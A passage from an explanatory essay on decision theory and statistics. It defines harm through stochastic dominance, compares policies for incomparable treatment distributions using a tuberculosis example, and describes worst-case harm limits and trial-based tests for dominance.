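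The proposal is to sort each action's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the tornado example, we compare 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, so the action makes no difference. In the coin example at the start of this section, we compare 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.1, so the action gains 0.1 in both cases.

For distributions in general, St Jules compares quantiles at each u between 0 and 1. This is the rank-preserving coupling, and under it the expected harm is

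∫ max(0, Q0(u) − Q1(u)) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This is zero exactly when no quantile is lower under the chosen action than under the default, which is the same condition as first-order dominance. Sorting thus finds no harm exactly when dominance holds.

When dominance fails, sorting the outcomes of each action and pairing them by rank gives the smallest expected harm that the two distributions allow. If two people rank in opposite orders under the two actions, rearranging their outcomes so that the orders match never increases their combined harm. Richens and colleagues' rule for unknown causal models instead uses the greatest possible harm.

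With surgery as the default, for instance, sorting the outcomes of the new drug gives these changes per 100 patients:

| Rank, from the worst outcome | After surgery | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Death | Death |
| 41 to 50 | Death | Survival with a disability |
| 51 to 55 | Survival with a disability | Survival with a disability |
| 56 to 70 | Full recovery | Survival with a disability |
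| 71 to 100 | Full recovery | Full recovery |

If full recovery is worth 1 and survival with a disability is worth d, the expected benefit is 0.1d and the expected harm is 0.15(1 − d). Someone who gives harm no extra weight prefers the drug if d is above 0.6, while someone with λ = 1 prefers it only if d is above 0.75. Harm-aversion can therefore still affect the choice after outcomes are sorted, but only where the default does better at some rank.

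The method also respects dominance between two alternatives to the default. In Greaves and colleagues' example, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 10 and 20 for option A, and 10 and 20 + x for option B. Compared with doing nothing, A gains 10 at both ranks, while B gains 10 at the lower rank and 10 + x at the higher, so the method favours B.

But sorting the total value of the world makes the result depend on people the action does not affect. In the earlier example with Ann and Bob, the action changed only Ann's prospects. Sorting Ann's outcomes alone shows no harm, because her 0 and 5 become 0 and 10. Sorting the totals shows a loss, because the lower total falls from 5 to 0. St Jules considers leaving unaffected people out, but notes that the method would then no longer respect dominance for total outcomes.

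### Replies on behalf of harm-aversion

St Jules also concedes that sorting loses some of the appeal of caring about differences, since we may think that the difference an action makes is the difference it makes in each state. A harm-averse person never rejects an action that statewise dominates the default, but she can deny that she has any reason to respect stochastic dominance, which doesn't depend on which outcome occurs in which state.

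This reply is most convincing when each state represents a different person. Suppose that under the default Ann has 0 and Bob has 1, while under the chosen action she has 1.1 and he has 0.1. Sorting the outcomes matches Bob's 1 with Ann's 1.1 and gives an expected harm of zero, but Bob still loses 0.9. But when a single patient faces the coin toss, the same person might gain or lose. If she cares only about her own outcome, she has good reason to accept the action before the toss.

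The snakebite case lies in between. Patients who know nothing about their genes all have reason to choose the new antidote, but some already have the condition that will make it fail. Someone could complain on behalf of those patients that the doctor's choice killed them. The doctor could answer that the patients would have agreed to it with the information available at the time.

Another defence is that people have special reason not to cause harm, even when causing it would improve the distribution of outcomes. St Jules, who objects to this as a consequentialist, suggests that it can look like concern for one's own innocence. Someone who believes in duties not to harm can reply that the duty is owed to the person at risk, for her protection. This also explains why the duty has less force in the roulette game, since a player can waive it by asking for the safer gun.

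Greaves and colleagues leave room for such duties, because their argument is about benevolence and they do not assume that benevolence is all of morality. They mention Bernard Williams's case of Jim, who can save a group of people by shooting one of them. Many philosophers who think Jim should shoot also think he has a strong moral reason not to. Greaves and colleagues find it harder to defend the cautious donor this way, because she usually sees herself as acting from benevolence. A doctor who refuses to risk killing a patient need not see her refusal as an act of benevolence.

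Dominance over total value is therefore a better standard for a donor than for someone with duties to particular people. Suppose the two officials' actions affect different patients. If both officials act, the total is certain to rise by 0.2, but one patient is certain to end up 0.9 worse off. A benevolent observer would want them to act. The patient who loses could still complain, although both patients would have had reason to agree before the coin toss, since acting improves each one's prospects. Bob has no such reason to agree to the action that helps Ann, because he knows from the start that he will lose.

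## What to do when neither distribution dominates

Two actions have *incomparable distributions* when neither dominates the other. Each action then has some outcome level that it is more likely than the other to reach, as with the new drug and surgery. The tuberculosis example that Sawant and Stensrud published in December 2025 has three options, and every pair is incomparable.

The patients in this hypothetical example have latent tuberculosis, which can become active and kill them. Strong antibiotics cure half of them but cause nausea. The other half do not complete the treatment and develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics have no side effects, but they cure only one patient in six and leave the rest with tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics. Out of every six patients, the numbers with each outcome are:

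| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Resistance to strong antibiotics | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Resistance to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five patients in six have latent tuberculosis or something better without treatment, compared with three on strong antibiotics and one on weak antibiotics. The dominance test therefore fails in each of these comparisons, and each failure shows that the chosen action harms some patients:

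| Default | Chosen action | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong antibiotics | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No treatment | Weak antibiotics | 2/3 | 5/6 |

The default doesn't dominate the chosen action in any of the three rows either, because the default's worst outcome is worse than the action's. For example, the patient can die if left untreated, but not if given either antibiotic.

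Second-order dominance does not settle the matter. If we use the numbers from 1 to 6 as a cardinal scale, all three options average 3.5, and the average shortfalls below each level are:

| Level | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Giving no treatment has the largest shortfall at level 2 and the smallest at level 4, so it is incomparable with both antibiotics. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones at level 3 and worse at level 5, so neither dominates the other.

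Sawant and Stensrud use the 1-to-6 scale only for illustration. They also give two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order, here called A and B:

| | 1-to-6 scale | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resistance to strong antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to weak antibiotics | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 9 | 9 |
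| Cure without side effects | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average with no treatment** | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| **Average with strong antibiotics** | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average with weak antibiotics** | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Scale A puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and scale B reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that for any ranking of the three options, some scale of this kind produces it.

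### Ranking by the probability of harm

A hospital might try to avoid choosing a scale by counting patients. It could adopt a new treatment whenever the treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms, compared with current practice. Suppose that everyone keeps the same rank under all three options:

| Patients out of six, from the worst off | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
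|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second and third | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth and fifth | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sixth | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for four patients in six, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for four in six, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for four in six. A hospital that always chose the option better for most patients would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics after one trial and to weak antibiotics after another. Most of its patients would then be worse off than with no treatment.

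The example comes from work on dice that beat one another in a circle, and it doesn't depend on ranks staying the same. Sawant and Stensrud show that the first two switches benefit more patients than they harm unless outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated. Even then, the switches benefit as many patients as they harm, so the rule still allows both.

Sawant and Stensrud argue that the circle arises because the rule ignores how much each person gains or loses. The rule gives the same weight to two very different benefits: strong antibiotics prevent one death in every six patients, while weak antibiotics may spare one in six some nausea as they are cured.

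The circle also requires the default to change. If the default is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak ones harm at least two thirds, so the ranking by harm is consistent. But if harm means doing worse than under the current standard of care, the default changes whenever a hospital adopts a new treatment.

Giving harm extra weight can stop the hospital from starting the cycle. If the hospital counts each patient harmed more than twice as much as each patient who benefits, it will reject both switches, whatever the coupling, and keep its current practice, whether that is no treatment or strong antibiotics.

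### Keeping the default or allowing the change

An institution could adopt a general policy of keeping the default unless another action dominates it. Because dominance is transitive, no series of changes under this policy would make the outcome distribution worse. But three hospitals with the same evidence and patients could keep using different treatments because they had started with different ones. The hospital that started with no treatment would leave at least half of its patients worse off than strong antibiotics would. Under this policy, that isn't harm, because giving no treatment is that hospital's default.

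The opposite policy is to allow any action that the default does not dominate. Tarsney defends a similar rule for rational choice, under which an option is permissible if and only if no other available option dominates it. Tarsney knows of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski.

As a test for harm, the permissive policy is very weak. It would allow a switch from no treatment to weak antibiotics, which is certain to make at least two thirds of patients worse off. It can also lead to a dominated result in two steps:

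| Step | Default | Chosen action | Why the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 for certain | 0 or 12 with equal chance | Only the chosen action can give 12 |
| Second | 0 or 12 with equal chance | 4 for certain | Only the default can give 0 |

After both steps, everyone has 4 instead of 5. Tarsney's rule would reject 4 if all three options were available at once, because 5 dominates it. The problem comes from comparing the options in pairs and forgetting the first default. An institution can avoid this particular result by also checking each change against every earlier default, but it would have to decide how far back to go.

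The first step can be reasonable for someone who likes risk, and the second for someone cautious. But nobody who maximises expected utility and prefers more to less could take both, because she would have to value the gamble at least as much as 5 and no more than 4.

### Measuring how far dominance fails

Both policies treat a tiny failure of dominance the same as a large one. An alternative is to measure the size of the failure using the area between the two curves where F1 is above F0:

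∫ max(0, F1(y) − F0(y)) dy.

This area equals the expected harm under the rank-preserving coupling, which is the smallest that any coupling allows, as the previous section explained. To see why they are equal, consider a person who loses 3 because she has 4 instead of 7. The levels y with Y1 ≤ y < Y0 form a stretch of length 3. For any person who loses, the length of this stretch equals the loss, so

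expected harm = ∫ P(Y1 ≤ y < Y0) dy.

Under the rank-preserving coupling, a person with rank U has Y1 ≤ y < Y0 exactly when F0(y) < U ≤ F1(y). This has probability max(0, F1(y) − F0(y)), and its integral over y is the area between the two curves where F1 lies above F0.

On the 1-to-6 scale, the minimum expected harm is two thirds of a point in all three tuberculosis comparisons. Under the rank-preserving coupling, two patients in six lose 2 points each in each of the first two switches, and four in six lose 1 point each in the switch from no treatment to weak antibiotics.

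In 2002, Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy introduced *almost stochastic dominance*, which divides this area by the total area between the curves. *Almost Dominance* (2023) gives their definition: the chosen action almost dominates the default, for some ε below 1/2, if

∫ max(0, F1(y) − F0(y)) dy / ∫ |F1(y) − F0(y)| dy ≤ ε.

The ratio on the left is the *violation ratio*. It is zero if the chosen action dominates and close to zero if it nearly does. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) lists two advantages of this approach: it can rank more pairs of distributions, and it shows how close each pair is to full dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies first- and second-order versions to the performance of AI models.

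In Tarsney's rescue example, the default is a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives, and the chosen action is a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. F1 is above F0 by 0.01 over the first 10 lives, an area of 0.1. Over the next 990 lives it is below F0 by 0.5, an area of 495. The violation ratio is about 0.0002, so the chosen action almost dominates the default even for a very small ε.

The ratio also shows which evaluators could still object. The case for keeping the default is strongest for an evaluator who gives as much weight as possible to outcomes in the range where the default does better. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes the evaluators covered by almost dominance as those for whom an extra unit at one level is never worth more than (1 − ε)/ε times what it is worth at any other. If the chosen action almost dominates, none of them prefers the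 default. In the rescue example, someone would have to value each of the first 10 lives at least 4,950 times as much as each later one to refuse the switch.

In the tuberculosis example, the violation ratio is 1/2 for every pair on the 1-to-6 scale. It is always 1/2 when the averages are equal, because the areas on either side then cancel. For the switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, the ratio is 0.21 on scale A and 0.78 on scale B. First-order dominance doesn't change when we stretch or compress the scale, and *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) argues that a measure of departures from dominance shouldn't either. The smallest possible fraction harmed, which is the largest gap between the curves, meets this requirement, but the violation ratio does not.

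The paper also shows that the ratio cannot be written as the probability that one outcome exceeds the other. A ratio of 0.21 therefore doesn't mean that the treatment harms 21 per cent of patients. Strong antibiotics harm at least a third of patients on any scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

Another problem with using the ratio to measure harm is that large gains can hide losses. Suppose everyone has 10 under the default, while under the chosen action 10 per cent of people have nothing and the rest have 100. The first area is 1 and the total is 82, so the ratio is only 0.012, even though one person in ten loses everything. If the winners received ten times as much, the ratio would fall further, but the least expected harm would still be 1, so the first area alone is the better guide.

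### Limiting the worst case

The smallest possible expected harm may be much smaller than the true figure. In August 2026, Scauda and colleagues proposed a method that limits the greatest possible expected harm instead. They think that it is often unrealistic to demand that a policy harm nobody, but that a policymaker can keep the harm to an acceptable level.

Their method starts from the treatments people already receive. It then looks for the changes that raise the average outcome most, provided that expected harm stays within a fixed limit under every coupling the data allow. When harm means the average loss, the worst case is the coupling that matches the best outcomes under one treatment with the worst under the other:

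greatest expected harm = ∫ max(0, Q0(1 − u) − Q1(u)) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

The policymaker sorts people by their recorded features and current treatment. Each group's *priority score* is the average gain from switching the group to its best treatment, divided by the greatest expected harm. She switches the groups with the highest scores first, until she reaches the limit. If she reaches it partway through a group, she switches a random part of that group.

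Scauda and colleagues illustrate this with three treatments and two kinds of patient. Suppose there are 100 people in each of these groups, and that each outcome is either good or bad:

| Patients and current treatment | Good outcomes now | Good outcomes with best treatment | Gain | Most harmed | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second kind, treatment A | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Second kind, treatment B | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |
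| First kind, treatment A | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| First kind, treatment C | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.3 |

If the policy may harm at most 10 people, the policymaker can switch both groups of the second kind and gain 70 good outcomes. If she instead started with the group that has the largest gain, she could switch only two thirds of it and would gain about 33.

The ranking depends on what she assumes about the coupling. If good outcomes under one treatment never make good outcomes under another less likely, the worst case is independence. The third group in the table then moves up to second, with a score of 9.5 against 9.2.

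When there are only two treatments, the method can be used even if neither distribution dominates. On scale A, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics raises average utility by 1.83, and the greatest expected harm is 1. If expected harm is limited to 0.5, the method gives the antibiotics to a random half of the patients. On scale B, switching lowers average utility, so the method switches nobody. The method therefore needs both a utility scale and a limit on harm.

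With three or more treatments, dominance matters again. Scauda and colleagues prove that their ranking is optimal if, for each kind of patient, the best treatment dominates all the others. Everyone who switches can then go straight to the best treatment, a move the researchers call *leapfrogging*. This condition always holds when outcomes are either good or bad, because the treatment with the highest success rate dominates the rest.

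They also show what can go wrong when the treatment with the highest average does not dominate every alternative. Suppose everyone now receives a treatment that gives 2 to 30 per cent of people and 0 to the rest. A second treatment gives everyone 1, and a third gives 2 to 60 per cent and 0 to the rest. The third has the highest average, 1.2, but does not dominate the second. If the limit on expected harm is 0.3, everyone can move to the second treatment, which raises the average from 0.6 to 1. Only half can move to the third before the limit is reached, which raises the average to 0.9.

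Scauda and colleagues tried the method on I-SPY2, a trial of drugs given to breast cancer patients before surgery. The data covered 987 patients with four types of tumour, in ten treatment groups including a control group. A good outcome was a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained at surgery. Among patients with triple-negative tumours, 16 of 85 in the control group had a complete response, compared with 19 of 29 on pembrolizumab.

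Triple-negative patients in the control group were the only group in the top tier for switching, both when ranked by average gain and when ranked by the priority score that assumes outcomes are not negatively correlated. With no assumption about the coupling, the top tier contained that group and two others. The rankings were very uncertain, because simulations suggested that with samples of this size, the method would correctly identify only about half of the top three or top six groups. Scauda and colleagues warn against using the results as clinical advice, partly because the trial assigned treatments using more detailed information than their analysis included.

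The limit applies to the population as a whole, so it does not guarantee protection for any particular person or group. A policymaker can add separate limits for different groups, but then a single priority score is usually not enough to find the best policy.

### A limit that holds in finite samples

Scauda and colleagues' theorems assume that the policymaker knows the outcome distributions. In practice she has to estimate them, and an error could lead her to exceed the limit. Jin and Egami's method (*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, 2026) addresses this problem for a single treatment and outcomes that are either good or bad. It keeps the probability of both treating and harming a new person at or below a chosen limit, however small the trial.

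The method divides the data from a randomised trial into two parts. The analyst uses the first part to build a score that estimates how favourable treatment is for people with given features. In the second part, she marks everyone the treatment might have harmed: treated people who had a bad outcome and untreated people who had a good one. To tighten the upper limit on the number harmed, she uses either treated or untreated people for each set of features, whichever she expects to give fewer possible victims.

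When a new person arrives, the analyst counts the marked people whose scores are at least as favourable as the new person's. The analyst adds one to this count and divides the sum by one more than the number of people in the comparison group. If the result is no higher than the limit, the new person receives the treatment.

This works because the new person and the comparison group come from the same population, so her position among them is random. If the analyst could mark exactly the people the treatment would harm, the chance that the new person was one of them and still received the treatment would be no higher than the limit. Marking everyone who might have been harmed can only increase the number of people marked and make treatment less likely. With a poor score, the method may withhold treatment from people who would benefit, but the guarantee still holds. If the estimates behind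 the score are accurate in large samples, the method approaches the best policy that respects the limit in the worst case. That policy also ranks people by average gain divided by greatest possible harm.

Jin and Egami compared their method with three others in simulations with a limit of 10 per cent, and the other three all exceeded the limit by a wide margin. One of them assumed that potential outcomes were not negatively correlated. That was false in the simulations, but nobody could have detected this from real trial data.

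They also applied the method to an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. In the treatment group the chatbot tried to talk them out of it, and in the control group it discussed something neutral. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. The treatment harmed anyone who would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The results for 667 people whose data had not been used to build the method's scores were:

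| Policy | People treated | Estimated limit on harm | Estimated good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal method, with a limit of 2.5% | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

Treating everyone would have passed the dominance test, since it raises the rate of good outcomes from 10 to 27.4 per cent. Limiting the worst case means withholding treatment from 62 people, which gives up about 2 percentage points of the gain. The guarantee holds only on average over everyone who might arrive, so some kinds of people may face a higher risk. Jin and Egami suggest applying the method separately within groups that need their own protection.

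### Dominance from background uncertainty

Someone who cares about the total value of the world may be able to avoid incomparability. Tarsney shows that uncertainty about everything else in the world can make one option dominate another, even if it would not without that uncertainty.

Suppose you can take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other. But the total value of the world also includes a large background amount that you cannot affect and do not know. For any total x, the gamble makes a difference to whether the world reaches x in only two cases:

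- The background is less than 2 below x and the gamble succeeds, so the world reaches x when it otherwise would not have.
- The background is at x or less than 1 above it and the gamble fails, so the world falls short of x when it otherwise would have reached it.

The gamble is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the comparison depends on how likely the background is to lie in each range. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3, the background is more likely to lie in the first range for every x, and the gamble therefore dominates doing nothing.

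Tarsney's general condition is that

area where F1 is below F0 / area where F1 is above F0 > r.

Here F1 and F0 describe the options without the background, and r is the largest factor by which the background density changes over a distance equal to the range of possible payoffs. For the gamble, the areas are 1 and 0.5, so their ratio is 2. The same areas give a violation ratio of 1/3.

The result requires the background to be independent of both the choice and its outcome, and its value to add to the value of that outcome. The background's distribution must also have *large tails*, meaning that its density falls by no more than some fixed proportion per unit, however far out. A normal distribution does not qualify, because its density falls by a growing proportion. If the tails are large enough, spreading the background out brings r closer to 1, and with enough spread, any option with a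 higher expected value dominates.

The spread of the background does not have to be enormous. Tarsney considers a background with a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates if p is above about 0.2523. If success instead saves 2,000 lives, the gamble has a higher expected value if p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if p is above about 0.003. The permissive rule therefore closely follows expected value for ordinary stakes, but lets people turn down gambles that depend on tiny chances of huge benefits.

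Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about total value should have this much background uncertainty, since we know so little about the size of the universe and how many beings in it can fare well or badly. Even if that is right, it does not reduce the harm to individuals. Adding the same background amount B to both potential outcomes leaves the difference unchanged:

(Y1 + B) − (Y0 + B) = Y1 − Y0.

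If the gamble fails, it still kills someone. The coupling in which nothing gets worse matches worlds where the gamble fails with different worlds whose background value was already lower. Tarsney sets aside duties not to kill when introducing the gamble. A test that passes an even chance of killing someone is clearly too weak for a regulator who wants to protect individuals.

The result could sometimes apply to one person's own prospects. Tarsney mentions a saver who cares only about her total wealth at retirement and is unsure what her other assets will be worth. If that uncertainty meets the result's conditions, choosing a risky fund with a higher expected return might give her a distribution of total wealth that dominates the one she would get from a safe fund. She could still lose by choosing the risky fund, but she would have good reason to accept the risk.

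Medical outcomes fit the conditions less well. A patient's other good or bad luck does not simply add to the value of her treatment, because if the treatment kills her, she loses any good luck she would have had later. Her background luck may also have a lowest possible value. In that case, a treatment whose worst outcome is worse than the default's can never dominate, because that outcome combined with the worst luck would give a lower total than any possible under the default.

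### Choosing a utility function

If none of these methods gives an acceptable answer, someone has to decide how good each outcome is. Once a regulator chooses a utility function, every pair of options has a ranking, and the rankings cannot be circular. Sawant and Stensrud see this as a major advantage of interventionist harm.

Researchers sometimes make this choice without saying so, by reducing several outcomes to two. If they counted only survival in the tuberculosis trials, the strong and weak antibiotics would tie for first. If they counted only cures, the strong antibiotic would come first, then the weak one, then no treatment. Each way of counting is a utility function that treats some of the six outcomes as equally good.

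A more open approach is to ask patients or the public. Health economists often use *quality-adjusted life years*, which weight each year of life by the person's state of health. If people give different answers, the regulator must decide how to combine them.

She may not need a precise scale, however. Let death have a utility of 0 and cure with side effects a utility of 1, and let l and r be the utilities of latent tuberculosis and resistance to strong antibiotics. Strong antibiotics have a higher expected utility than no treatment if

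(r + 1)/2 > 5l/6.

If l, the value given to latent tuberculosis, is below 0.6, strong antibiotics are better however bad resistance is, as long as resistance is no worse than death. Scale A puts l at 5/9, just below that threshold, while scale B puts it at 8/9. People who disagree about the other outcomes can therefore still agree on strong antibiotics if they all think latent tuberculosis is bad enough.

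On scale A, strong antibiotics raise the average from 4.2 to 6, so they cause no interventionist harm. They still leave at least a third of patients worse off than no treatment would, because that bound depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on the values the scale assigns them. A regulator who approves them based on scale A should say that the benefits justify this harm rather than that the drugs cause no harm.

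## Testing for dominance with trial data

So far we have mostly treated the two outcome distributions as known, but a trial provides only a sample from each. By chance, the sample curves may cross even though the chosen action dominates in the whole population, or the chosen action may dominate in the sample but not in the population.

Most tests start from the assumption, called the *null hypothesis*, that the chosen action dominates, and look for evidence against it. Daniel McFadden studied a test of this kind in 1989, and Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed versions for first-order, second-order and higher-order dominance. Their tests resemble the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two distribution curves.

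### A test based on the largest gap

Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to the new drug and 100 to surgery, the default, and the results match the shares in the earlier example:

| Outcome | Share at or below it, drug | Share at or below it, surgery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Survival with a disability | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Full recovery | 1 | 1 | 0 |

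A positive difference counts against the drug. The test has four steps:

1. Find the largest difference, which is 0.15 here.
2. Put all 200 results in one pool. Draw 200 results from it at random, allowing repeats, and call the first 100 "drug" and the rest "surgery".
3. Find the largest difference between these two artificial groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000. The share of repetitions with a difference of at least 0.15 is the p-value.

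The p-value here is about 0.03. If we reject hypotheses with a p-value below 0.05, as researchers usually do, we reject the hypothesis that the drug dominates surgery.

Step 2 simulates the case where the two treatments have identical distributions. Of all the cases where the drug weakly dominates, this is the one where chance most often produces a large positive difference. So a test that wrongly rejects dominance 5 per cent of the time in this case will do so no more often in the others.

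The largest gap between the true curves equals the smallest possible fraction harmed, so the 0.15 also estimates that fraction. The estimate tends to be too high, because even samples from identical distributions usually show some gap by chance. To test second-order dominance, we can compare average shortfalls instead of shares. Barrett and Donald use simulation and resampling to find p-values for this test.

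If outcomes are continuous and each group has n people, the chance of a gap of D or more between samples from identical distributions is approximately

exp(−nD²).

The test therefore rejects dominance at the 5 per cent level when D is greater than about 1.73/√n. This threshold is 17 percentage points with 100 people in each group, 5.5 with 1,000 and 1.7 with 10,000. It is lower in the drug example because a chance gap can appear at only two levels.

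These steps assume that the two groups contain different people. Researchers comparing AI models can often do better, because they can give two models the same tasks and count how often the new one does worse. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* compares models' scores for dominance to measure risk. Such a comparison tests for harm only if one of the models is the default, such as the one already in use.

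### The choice of null hypothesis

If the trial had only 40 patients in each group, with the same percentages, the largest gap would still be 0.15. But the p-value would be about 0.16, so we would not reject dominance. A regulator who took this as a pass would be approving the drug because the trial was small.

Tests can even fail to reject dominance in both directions. Firpo and colleagues' first-order tests on the Connecticut incomes, for example, did not reject dominance by either programme, although each can dominate the other only if the two distributions are identical.

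Abadie (2000), in *Bootstrap Tests for the Effect of a Treatment*, used resampling tests to study how military service in Vietnam affected veterans' later civilian earnings. Service reduced earnings, apparently mostly in the lower part of the distribution. The tests did not reject the hypothesis that the earnings distribution without service first-order dominates the distribution with service, but that doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true.

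Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, reverse the null hypothesis. They start by assuming that the chosen action does not dominate, so that rejecting this assumption leaves dominance as the only possibility. One method, which Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed in 1994, calculates a t statistic at each level y:

t(y) = [F0(y) − F1(y)] / √[F0(y)(1 − F0(y))/n0 + F1(y)(1 − F1(y))/n1].

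F0 and F1 are the sample curves, and n0 and n1 are the sizes of the two groups. The analyst infers dominance at the 5 per cent significance level only if the smallest t statistic is above 1.645. If the chosen action does not dominate, there is some level at which it does no better than the default. At that level, t exceeds 1.645 at most about 5 per cent of the time, so the smallest t cannot exceed 1.645 more often than that.

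For the new drug, the two approaches give these results:

| Default | Patients in each group | Null: the drug dominates | Null: the drug does not dominate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 40 | Not rejected | Not rejected (smallest t is 1.63) | Undecided |
| No treatment | 100 | Not rejected | Rejected (smallest t is 2.58) | The drug dominates |
| Surgery | 40 | Not rejected (p = 0.16) | Not rejected | Undecided |
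| Surgery | 100 | Rejected (p = 0.03) | Not rejected | The drug does not dominate |

A regulator who requires evidence of dominance would approve the drug only in the second row. A regulator who refuses only when there is evidence against dominance would approve it in the first three rows. The first rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to change the default, which seems right for a test meant to certify that an action is harmless.

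### A rare severe side effect

A hypothetical new painkiller relieves pain better than the default but kills one patient in 1,000. The default kills nobody, so the new drug fails the dominance test. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group has a 37 per cent chance of recording no deaths, in which case the new drug may dominate the default in the sample.

Even if three patients died, the gap at death would be only 0.003, far below the threshold of about 0.055 for continuous outcomes. A gap of 0.001 would reach the standard test's threshold only with about 3 million patients in each group. Statisticians have since modified the resampling to detect more failures of dominance without too many false alarms.

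A test of deaths alone needs far fewer patients. If the painkiller made no difference and five patients in the trial died, the chance that all five were in the painkiller group would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Five deaths against none would therefore be significant. With about 6,700 patients in each group, there would be an 80 per cent chance of at least five deaths. A regulator who already suspects a particular severe side effect should test for it separately.

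Reversing the null hypothesis to assume that the painkiller fails to dominate prevents false assurance when nobody dies. The two sample curves are equal at death, so the analyst cannot reject that hypothesis. But the regulator would remain undecided even if the painkiller were harmless, because a trial of 1,000 patients without a death is compatible with a death rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

### Restricted dominance

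When outcomes are continuous, no trial is large enough to establish dominance over the whole range. Suppose the chosen action dominates in the sample. The lowest outcome in the trial then belongs to someone in the default group. At that level the default's sample curve is 1/n0 and the other is zero, so

t = √[n0/(n0 − 1)].

This is about 1 in any reasonably large trial, so it cannot reach 1.645. Adding patients does not help, because there is always a lowest observation with almost no information around it. The same problem arises at the highest observation.

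If the lowest three outcomes all belong to the default group, t rises to about 1.73. This is still weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about one time in eight if the groups had equal sizes and identical distributions. The formula for t relies on a normal approximation that works badly with so few observations.

Davidson and Duclos therefore test for *restricted dominance*, which only requires the chosen action to do better between a lower and an upper limit. The analyst can choose the limits in advance for ethical reasons. For example, someone studying poverty may think that everybody below a certain income is equally deprived, so differences below it do not matter. Alternatively, she can look for the widest range over which the data support dominance. That range usually grows with the sample size, so it reflects how much the data can show rather than which outcomes matter.

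The range over which a test can establish dominance can be narrow even in a large sample. Davidson and Duclos compared incomes, adjusted for household size, in samples of about 25,000 from the United Kingdom and 49,600 from the United States around the year 2000. At the 5 per cent level, they could establish dominance by the British distribution only between $1,550 and $5,680. For any poverty line in that range, a smaller share of people was therefore poor in Britain than in the United States.

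Restricted dominance is a less reassuring test for harm because it leaves out differences among the worst outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of patients end up with a severe disability under the default and nobody dies, while under the chosen action 5 per cent die and nobody has a severe disability. If the range starts at severe disability, the chosen action can pass the restricted test despite introducing a risk of death, because only 5 per cent of patients have a severe disability or worse, compared with 10 per cent under the default.

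The problem in the tails need not arise when outcomes fall into a few categories and enough people are in the worst and best ones. In the drug trial, many patients die in both groups, so the data can establish that the drug dominates no treatment over the full range of outcomes.

Davidson and Duclos also improved the accuracy of the test in small samples. They adjust the weights on the observed results just enough to make the two sample curves touch at one point, then draw new samples from the adjusted distributions. In simulations where the true curves touched at one point, a test at the 5 per cent level should have wrongly inferred dominance 5 per cent of the time. These are the rates they found:

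| Size of the larger sample | Normal approximation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,024 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Too low a rate makes the test miss real dominance. The test had very little power to detect dominance in samples of up to about 500 when it used the normal approximation, but it had some power in samples as small as 64 when it used resampling.

### Gains and losses under Jobs First

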